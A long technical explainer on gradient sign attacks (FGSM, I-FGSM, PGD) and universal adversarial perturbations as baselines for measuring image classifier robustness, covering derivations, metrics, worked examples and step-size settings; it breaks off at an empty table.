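# Iterative gradient sign attacks and universal perturbations as baselines for testing the robustness of image classifiers

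## What a reference attack measures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Today's classifiers are neural networks, and they do well on ordinary photographs. But someone who can see how a network computes its answer can usually change its label for a picture by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure for producing it an attack.

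A robust classifier keeps the right label under every small change to a picture. Nobody can try every change, so researchers estimate robustness by attacking the classifier and counting how often it makes a mistake. Two attacks have become common baselines. An iterative gradient sign attack works on one picture at a time and changes it in many small steps. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the classifier's answer on most pictures when added to them.

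### Logits, loss and gradient

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. (Many papers rescale this range to 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels appears as 8/255.) The network uses these numbers to compute one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

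Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship, which correspond to probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, here 0.14. If a small change to the pixels moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 0, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.37, the loss rises to 1.00, and the label becomes "dog". So an attacker who wants a wrong label can look for pixel changes that raise the loss.

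The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels supplies the direction. It holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises when that value goes up a little. Training uses gradients too, but training adjusts the network's weights, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the pixel gradient as

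∇loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, with the sum over all classes i other than y,

where y is the true class, z the logits and p the probabilities. A small step along this gradient mostly lowers the logit of the true class and raises its rivals, with the likeliest rivals weighing most. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Each pass counts as a query, the unit of attack cost.

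### What the attacker may do

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues formally defined the problem as finding the smallest perturbation to an image that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong label, while every pixel stays in its valid range. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they approximated the solution. In much of the later work, researchers instead fix a distortion budget, ε, and ask whether any perturbation within it produces a wrong label.

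A budget limits the size of a perturbation, which can be measured in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes one value by 3 levels, another by 4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the perturbation has size 4 in the ℓ∞ norm and 5 in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ budget lets an attack change every pixel at once, as long as each change is small.

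The attacker's aim also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

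The result of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can compute its gradients. Without that access, the attacker can build adversarial examples on a surrogate model, a different network they do have access to, and hope that the examples transfer to the target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend testing defences in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

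### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A tester wants to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget. Measuring it requires determining, for each image, whether any allowed perturbation causes a wrong label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if each may change by up to 8 levels in either direction, the image has up to 17^3072 variants. Some methods are faster than checking every variant, but the exact problem is NP-hard, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, so no known method solves it quickly for every network.

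An attack searches that region for a perturbed image that the classifier mislabels. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on that image. If it fails, either the region holds no adversarial example or the search missed one, and the tester can't tell which from the failure alone. Testers usually count the original image as robust in both cases, so the accuracy that remains after the attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

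In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 8 levels. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under an attack of a single gradient step, 50.0% under seven smaller steps, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network was the same each time and only the search improved. All three attack figures are valid upper bounds on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbations of that size, and 45.8% is the most informative because it is the lowest.

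It is harder to say how far such a figure lies above the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The figure for a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but 13 of the 49 networks lost more than ten percentage points, and eight of those lost more than thirty. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, tested ImageNet networks from a public collection of models trained for robustness. They report that a plain iterative sign attack typically comes within 1% of the figure from a set of attacks that needs much more computation. The two results are compatible because a simple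 attack can be close to the best available on networks that don't obstruct gradients and still greatly overestimate robustness on others.

For some networks, a verifier can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. A verifier is a program that tries to prove, for a given image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with such proofs in mind, for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Their verifier certified 65.1% of the test images, and AutoAttack left 68.4% correctly labelled, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. They also attacked a second network, which they had trained on adversarial examples and not for provability. It still labelled 72.4% of the images correctly under the same attack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the paper lists its certified accuracy as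 roughly zero. The second network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody has shown that it is.

Proofs are an incomplete substitute for attacks. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the best provably robust networks still offer a worse trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy than networks whose robustness is supported only by attacks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), which studies provable training, also reports accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete proof could establish.

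### Three scores for the same ten images

Papers report the outcome of an attack using several measures that are not interchangeable. Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly before any attack.

| Image | True label | Label before attack | Label after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
| 2 | dog | dog | cat |
| 3 | ship | ship | plane |
| 4 | truck | truck | car |
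| 5 | frog | frog | bird |
| 6 | deer | deer | horse |
| 7 | horse | horse | horse |
| 8 | bird | bird | bird |
| 9 | plane | ship | bird |
| 10 | car | truck | truck |

Robust accuracy under an attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly. Only images 7 and 8 are still labeled correctly, so robust accuracy is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label, but papers differ on which images to count. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) counts only those the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. If a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly and the attack makes it mislabel six of those eight, the rate is 75%. *SoundBreak* (2026) uses the same rule for attacks on sound, because otherwise the classifier's own mistakes would inflate the attack's score.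 Some papers count every image, including *ASP* (2018), which defines attack success rate as one minus accuracy. By that definition the same attack scores 80%, because the two images that were already mislabeled also count.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes after the attack, regardless of the true label. The predicted label changed for images 1 to 6 and for image 9, which went from one wrong label to another. The fooling rate is therefore 7 out of 10, or 70%.

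The quantities above come to 20%, 75%, 80% and 70% for the same attack on the same network. Their names do not help much because usage varies, so a reader has to look up the formula. For example, *SAIPAS* (2025), which uses radar images, gives the name "fooling rate" to the quantity that came to 75% above.

If the perturbation had changed the prediction for image 9 to "plane", its true label, the fooling rate would still be 70%, even though the perturbation would have corrected a mistake. Robust accuracy would then depend on which paper's definition is used. The formula of Dong and colleagues counts every image with a correct label after the attack and would give 30%. Doldo and colleagues also require a correct label before the attack, so their figure would stay at 20%. The stricter rule fits the idea of a worst case better, since an attacker can always choose to add no perturbation.

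When robust accuracy follows the stricter rule, the success rate that Dong and colleagues use equals one minus robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unaltered images. In the example, this is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. For the network from Mądry's group, 87.3% and 45.8% give a success rate of about 47.5%. Robust accuracy can't be converted into the fooling rate in this way, because the fooling rate also depends on what happens to images that were misclassified before the attack. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) criticises the fooling rate at length for not measuring how bad the new label is, since a switch between two similar dogs counts as much as a switch from a dog to an aeroplane.

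### Two uses of a baseline

A reference attack, or baseline, is an attack that many researchers run in much the same way, so that people who weren't involved in an experiment can interpret its results. It serves two purposes.

One use of a reference attack is to test a defence. The tester keeps the attack fixed and measures how much accuracy the network retains. An undefended network retains almost none. Doldo and colleagues found that an iterative sign attack needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255. A defence that does no better has failed, and the tester can stop. Surviving the attack is only a first check, because Carlini and colleagues warn that default attack settings suit the defences that existed when the settings were tuned, so a new defence should also be tested with an attack adapted to it.

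The other use of a reference attack is to judge a new attack. The network and the budget stay fixed, and the new attack has to reduce robust accuracy further than the baseline does. This requires a network that still classifies some images correctly under the baseline attack. In the comparison in *ASP*, an iterative sign attack scored 99.0% and a rival method 98.9%, both too close to the maximum to rank the two attacks.

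Running a baseline attack carelessly biases the results in favour of whoever runs it. It makes a new defence look stronger than it is, or a new attack look like a bigger advance than it is.

### The two baselines

Three papers developed the iterative sign attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. They presented it as evidence that networks behave too linearly and as a fast way to generate training examples. Carlini and colleagues later warned against using it alone to test robustness. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many smaller ones, keeping the total perturbation within ε. They called this the basic iterative method, and others call it I-FGSM. They used it to make adversarial images that they printed and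 photographed with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the network. Mądry and colleagues ran the same update from random starting points, called it projected gradient descent (PGD), and used it both to train networks and to test them. I-FGSM and PGD are so similar that testing with both adds little.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) searches for a single pattern, within a fixed budget, that changes the predicted label of most natural images, so that an attacker does not need to look at each image. The patterns were computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested on the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to compute them. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 levels out of 255, the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted label changed, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six standard networks. These rates cannot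 be converted into robust accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly under attack. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) compares newer universal attacks with the original.

Iterative sign attacks and universal perturbations differ mainly in when the computation happens. An iterative sign attack starts afresh for each image. Doldo and colleagues calculate that, at a thousand steps per image, one test on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on the whole dataset. A universal perturbation is computed once in advance, and applying it to a new image then takes a single addition, with no gradient or access to the network.

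A universal perturbation is harder to find than a perturbation for a single image. An attacker who works image by image can use the strongest universal pattern too, and may find a better perturbation for each image where that pattern fails. Under the same budget, an ideal single-image attack therefore leaves robust accuracy no higher than an ideal universal attack does. Accuracy under a universal perturbation, measured against the true labels, is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though usually a looser one. A network that withstands every universal pattern can still be fooled on each image by a perturbation made for that image.

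## From one gradient sign step to many

An iterative sign attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, which indicates whether increasing a pixel value would raise or lower the loss. It moves every value by the same amount, regardless of how strongly that value affects the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this is the best single step an attacker can take if the loss is linear over the length of the step.

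### Deriving the sign step

Write x for the image, y for its true label, L for the loss and g for the gradient of the loss at x. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly the gradient times the perturbation, summed over all n pixel values:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1·δ_1 + g_2·δ_2 + … + g_n·δ_n

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets each δ_i lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If g_i is positive, the best δ_i is ε. If g_i is negative, the best δ_i is −ε. If g_i is zero, every allowed value does equally well, a case that *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) spells out. The best perturbation is therefore

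δ = ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g by 1, −1 or 0. Each term then contributes ε·|g_i|, and the linearised loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁.

The perturbation uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately. Even a pixel with a weak effect may as well move the full distance, since moving it less doesn't let any other pixel move more. An ℓ2 budget is shared across pixels, so the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. In work on training networks, *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) also proves that the sign gives the steepest direction under the ℓ∞ norm and that the gain is the gradient's ℓ1 norm.

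Goodfellow and colleagues turned the result into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues also used the formula to explain why images are so easy to attack. Take a linear model with n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m. The sign perturbation changes its output by ε·m·n. The perturbation stays invisible because no pixel changes by more than ε, but its effect on the output grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. They trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with random noise of ±ε on every pixel, and these networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% without the noise and 17.9% after training on FGSM images.

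The growth with n is probably slower than the linear formula suggests. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, takes 268,203 values per image, 87 times as many as a CIFAR-10 network. If the average gradient entry were equally large in both, the same ε would raise the linearised loss 87 times as much. But *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard networks, before training starts, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows only with the square root of n, because individual entries shrink as images get larger. The factor is then about 9, so large images are still more exposed than small ones.

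FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through an increasing function. The perturbation that moves the sum furthest toward the wrong class is therefore also the most damaging one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a sign step of ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

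Neural networks are not linear, but how close they come is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that they are too linear. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of rescaled CIFAR-10 images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images splits into regions and the network's output is linear inside each one. If the linear account were right, an image and its FGSM version should usually lie in the same region. They don't, and the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

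That result is stronger evidence against the explanation than against the attack, since moving in a direction can raise the loss even if the loss doesn't rise linearly. But it means that a gradient computed at the clean image can become inaccurate well before the perturbation reaches size ε. The obvious remedy is to take a shorter step and recompute the gradient.

### A two-pixel example

Take an "image" with two pixel values, x1 and x2, and suppose the loss is

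L = x1 − x1² + 0.5·x2.

The attack starts at (0, 0) with a budget of ε = 1, so each value may end anywhere between −1 and 1. The gradient is (1 − 2·x1, 0.5), which is (1, 0.5) at the start. Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). Under the linearised loss, this step would gain 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, but the actual loss at (1, 1) is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The first pixel overshoots because its contribution, x1 − x1², peaks at x1 = 0.5 and returns to zero at x1 = 1.

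Four steps of 0.25, with a fresh gradient each time, do better:

| Step | Position | Gradient there | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3125 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.75) | (0, 0.5) | 0.625 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.75 |

After two steps, the first pixel's gradient is zero, so that pixel stops changing while the second continues to the limit of the budget. The final loss of 0.75 is the highest in the allowed square.

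A larger budget can even make the single step worse. With ε = 2, FGSM lands on (2, 2), where the loss is 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, lower than at the start. The larger square contains the smaller one, so its maximum loss is at least as high. FGSM misses that maximum because it moves every pixel whose gradient isn't zero by the full ε.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues wrote the repeated step as follows, with α for the step size and t for the number of steps taken so far:

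x_0 = x
x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

This is the basic iterative method, or I-FGSM. The clip operation keeps each pixel value between x − ε and x + ε, where x is the pixel's value in the original image, not the previous step, and within the valid range from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and one that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255.

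"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" used a step size of one pixel level and took min(ε + 4, 1.25·ε) steps. This gives 10 steps at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Above ε = 16, the number of steps is ε + 4, so ε = 32 gets 36. The rule is a heuristic that allows enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget, with a few to spare, while keeping the computation manageable. Later work tunes the step size and the number of steps more carefully.

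Their targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label where the basic method raises the loss for the true one, so the plus becomes a minus:

x_(t+1) = clip( x_t − α · sign(∇L(x_t, y_LL)) )

Here y_LL is the class that the network finds least likely for the clean image.

Kurakin and colleagues ran all of these attacks against Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM cut accuracy roughly in half at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until ε = 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where the perturbation makes the images unrecognizable to people too.

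Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave exact figures for such a network. It labelled about 78% of the unaltered images correctly. FGSM left between 31% and 37% correct for budgets from 2 to 32. The other attacks left these percentages:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
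| I-FGSM | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Least-likely-class method, iterated | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The single step towards the least likely class leaves more images correctly classified at ε = 16 than at ε = 8. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so the step is overshooting on a real network, as it did in the two-pixel example.

Iteration alone does not prevent the attack from levelling off, however. Under I-FGSM, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point between ε = 8 and ε = 16, and Kurakin and colleagues report that the attack stops improving past ε = 48. Accuracy keeps falling towards zero only under the iterated least-likely-class method. This method should have the harder task, since it aims for one particular wrong label out of a thousand, yet at ε = 16 it leaves 0.7% of the images correctly classified, compared with 25.9% for I-FGSM. The choice of loss mattered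 more here than the number of steps, and about a quarter of the images appeared robust under I-FGSM but were not.

The same paper has the clearest early case against testing with a single step. The researchers trained a second network on images made with the one-step least-likely-class attack. The iterated version of the attack cut this network's accuracy from 77.6% on clean images to 3.0%. The one-step version at ε = 8 only cut it to 74.5%, so a test with that version alone would have made the defence look nearly complete.

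A network trained on FGSM itself labelled 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, so the attack seemed to help. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way, and the network had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that did not use the true label. For this reason, they advise against measuring robustness with FGSM.

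### PGD and the random start

Mądry and colleagues kept the update and changed the starting point. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) first moves every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε and then proceeds as I-FGSM does:

x_0 = x + u, with each u_i drawn uniformly from −ε to ε
x_(t+1) = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) )

"Projection" means moving a point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget the region is a box, and the nearest point is the one that clipping produces. The two updates are therefore identical. ("Descent" refers to the negative of the loss, which falls as the loss rises.)

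A random start makes it worthwhile to run the attack more than once. I-FGSM has no random element, so a second run repeats the first. PGD can run from twenty random starting points, and the tester counts the image as misclassified if any of these runs, called restarts, succeeds.

Mądry and colleagues used random restarts to test how well PGD maximizes the loss. A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, so an attack that climbs from one starting point may stop at a low peak. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the final losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

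From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find local maxima of the loss much higher than those PGD finds, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They conceded that there might be isolated, higher maxima that gradients don't lead to.

Their MNIST figures fit the conjecture loosely. The network had trained against PGD with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

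| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Restarts lowered the 40-step accuracy by almost three points. The peaks reached from different starts are similar but not equal, so for an image close to a change of label, the best of twenty starts can succeed where a typical one fails. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2 levels with ε = 8, and twenty steps reduced accuracy to the 45.8% already mentioned. Thirty steps with a different loss function, taken from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, left accuracy at 46.8%, so changing the loss did not make the attack stronger there.

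This was good evidence in 2017 for the networks tested, but the conjecture has not held as a general rule. AutoAttack later lowered the measured accuracy under attack of a network from Mądry's group only slightly, as the conjecture predicts, but lowered that of several other defences by more.

The random start itself seems to matter little, though this evidence comes from one network and one setting. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven steps. Robust accuracy was 43.2% from a random start and 43.27% from the clean image. However, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) holds that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness, because repeated runs cover more of the space.

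### One update under several names

In this usage, the only difference between I-FGSM and PGD is that I-FGSM starts at the clean image and PGD starts at a random point. Many papers use the names differently.

*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes software that offers the basic iterative method (I-FGSM) and PGD as separate attacks, with the random start as an optional setting of PGD. With that setting off, PGD is the same as I-FGSM. *DeepProv* (2025) describes PGD as starting "usually" from zero or from a random point, which covers both attacks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning* (2019) credits PGD to Kurakin and colleagues and uses the name for their update.

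Others distinguish the attacks by step size. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) defines I-FGSM with a step of ε/T, where T is the number of steps, and without clipping to the budget ε, which T such steps can't exceed. But this attack is weaker than the original. With ε = 8 and ten steps, a pixel moves 0.8 levels at a time, and if its gradient points the other way once, it ends 6.4 levels from its original value. Under the settings of Kurakin and colleagues, ten steps of one level each, the same pixel can still end 8 levels away.

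The formulas printed in papers can also be wrong. The CleverHans report leaves the sign out of its formula for the fast gradient sign method. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) cites both Kurakin and Mądry for an update with the raw gradient, which neither used. Even the formula in the paper by Mądry and colleagues mistakenly evaluates the gradient at the original image x instead of the current point x_t. An attack that followed this formula would take every step in the same direction and, if it started from the clean image, would end where FGSM does. To know which attack a paper used, a reader needs the starting point, step size, number of steps and number of restarts, and often has to look for them in the code.

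### Does the attack need the sign?

The derivation shows that the sign gives the best step if no pixel may move more than a fixed amount in that step. FGSM takes only one step, so the budget ε sets this limit. In an iterative attack, ε limits only the total change to each pixel, so a single step can move one pixel by 3 levels and another by 0.1 as long as both stay within ε of their original values. The argument for the sign in FGSM therefore does not apply to I-FGSM, and attackers can try other updates.

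According to Mądry and colleagues, keeping the sign makes the step size easier to choose. In the two-pixel example, if the raw gradient replaces the sign and the step size stays at 0.25, the second pixel moves only 0.125 per step because its gradient is 0.5. After four steps it has reached only 0.5, and the loss is about 0.50. A step size of 0.5 raises the final loss to 0.75, the same as with the sign. But if the whole loss were a thousand times smaller, the raw gradient would need a step size of 500, while the sign attack would not change. When Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks, they searched step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε for the sign version and from 1 to beyond 30,000 for the raw gradient.

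One drawback of taking the sign is that it treats a pixel with a tiny gradient like one with a huge gradient. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure this distortion by the angle between the gradient and its sign, whose cosine is ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂). For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the angle is 33.7 degrees. If the entries of a gradient with many entries followed a normal distribution, it would be about 37 degrees. A fixed sign step also stays the same size near the optimum, whereas a raw-gradient step shrinks. With sign steps of 0.3 in the two-pixel example, the first pixel jumps back and forth between 0.3 and 0.6 and never stops at its optimum of 0.5.

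Yang and colleagues made the most direct white-box test of the raw gradient. Simply dropping the sign weakened the attack. With seven steps at ε = 8/255 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 43.19% with the sign and 44.54% without it. They attribute this to clipping. When strong gradients push a pixel far past the edge of the budget, clipping returns it to the edge, and one weak gradient in the opposite direction can then move it inwards, however strong the earlier gradients were.

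Their remedy, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation. The attack adds each new gradient to this copy and clips it only to compute the gradient and to produce the final image. A pixel whose perturbation has gone far past the limit therefore needs large or repeated gradients in the opposite direction to come back within it. On the same network, RGD reached 42.88%.

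That is a gain of 0.3 points over the sign attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 19 combinations of network and budget, tuning the step size for every method. RGD left the network with lower accuracy than the sign attack did in 17 combinations and tied in two, so the advantage is real, but the largest gap was 1.15 points. Even the raw gradient beat the sign attack in four. The gap between RGD and the sign attack also narrowed as the number of steps rose from 5 to 20. When they put two RGD steps at the start of a 100-step attack from AutoAttack, the largest gain was a third of a point.

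Rescaled gradients are a compromise between the two. Cheng and colleagues scale the gradient so that the step has the same ℓ2 length as a sign step. This keeps the gradient's exact direction and moves pixels with large gradients further than α. They tested this on 1,000 images with ε = 16 and ten steps. I-FGSM already succeeded on nearly every image against the network whose gradients they used, which left little room for improvement. But rescaling improved transfer, raising the rate at which images built on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 from 29.4% to 41.9%.

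A second version with an adjustable factor reached 48.7%, but this number is harder to interpret. Cheng and colleagues chose the factor using success rates on the same target models for which they reported results. At that value, more than half of the pixel values take steps larger than α before clipping, so the attack differs from I-FGSM in step length as well as direction.

An earlier unsigned attack shows how much such scaling matters. Kurakin and colleagues had tried a single step with the gradient rescaled to an ℓ2 length of ε. When ε is 16, this step changes a typical value in an Inception image by only about 0.03 levels, because the length is spread over 268,203 values. FGSM changes a value by 16 levels, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of taking the sign by comparing the two attacks.

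*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that gradient entries are often so small that rounding errors distort the result of rescaling. Its method therefore averages over several sampled points near the image.

Tao and colleagues analyse sign attacks using optimisation theory. Taking the sign of a gradient entry is the same as dividing it by its absolute value, so a sign attack is an ordinary gradient attack in which each pixel has its own step size, set only by the latest gradient. They instead base the step size on an average of all squared gradients so far, as AdaGrad, a well-known method for training networks, does. (The "adaptive matrix" of their title is the diagonal matrix of these step sizes.) A pixel whose gradient was large in the past but is small now then takes a small step, whereas a sign attack would give it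 a full one. They prove that the momentum version of their attack, which also accumulates past gradients in the step direction, converges if the loss is concave within the budget, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes above it. Simple counterexamples rule out such a guarantee for sign steps. It is unclear whether the proof matters in practice, because the restart experiments found many separate peaks in the loss of real networks, which a concave loss cannot have.

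On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, the AdaGrad attack fooled the network it was built on 99.8% of the time and I-FGSM 99.6%, a difference of two images. The AdaGrad attack usually transferred slightly better to other networks. Against one ordinary network it succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 24.9% for I-FGSM, but against an adversarially trained Inception v3 it succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for I-FGSM.

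## Step size, number of steps and restarts

Besides the budget, an iterative sign attack has three main settings: the step size α, the number of steps T and the number of starting points. These affect how well the attack searches the set of allowed perturbations, but do not change the set itself. A bad choice can make the attack weaker than a single FGSM step.

### Reach

Each step moves a pixel value by at most α, so T steps from the clean image move it by at most T·α. If T·α is below ε, the attack can't use its whole budget. With ε = 8 levels and ten steps of 0.5 levels each, no pixel ends more than 5 levels from its original value, so a tester who reports a result for ε = 8 has only tested ε = 5.

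*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) documents a PGD attack on tabular cybersecurity data that was too weak because its steps were too small. Reviewers of an earlier paper had found it odd that ten steps of 0.01 did less damage than FGSM. In a rerun with five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10, the attack grew stronger as the step size increased, and it did more damage than FGSM at 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, so the attack cannot use all of a larger budget.

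If T·α equals ε, a pixel that starts at its clean value can reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) uses one such setting, ten steps of 0.003 with ε = 0.03. It also tests 20 steps of 0.0075, which allow a total movement of 5ε. With that step size, transferred examples caused the largest drops in accuracy for two of the network types. The number of steps and the step size both changed, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

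An attack with a random start must be able to move each pixel farther, because a pixel that starts at −ε must travel 2ε to reach the opposite edge. A common rule sets α = 2.5·ε/T, which allows a total movement of 2.5ε for any number of steps. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies the rule with a random start, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) applies it with ten steps, which makes each step ε/4. Under this rule, going from 10 to 100 steps also shrinks each step from ε/4 to ε/40, so comparing the two runs does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

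### Oscillation

Steps can also be too large. In the two-pixel example, where the loss is x1 − x1² + 0.5·x2, sign steps of 0.3 make the first pixel alternate between 0.3 and 0.6, because its gradient changes sign each time the pixel crosses the optimum at 0.5.

Halving the step to 0.15 brings the pixel to 0.45, after which it alternates between 0.45 and 0.6. Another halving, starting from 0.45, takes it to 0.525. Each halving lets the attack get closer to the optimum, but smaller steps also take longer to get there:

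| Step size | Highest loss within 4 steps | Highest loss within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
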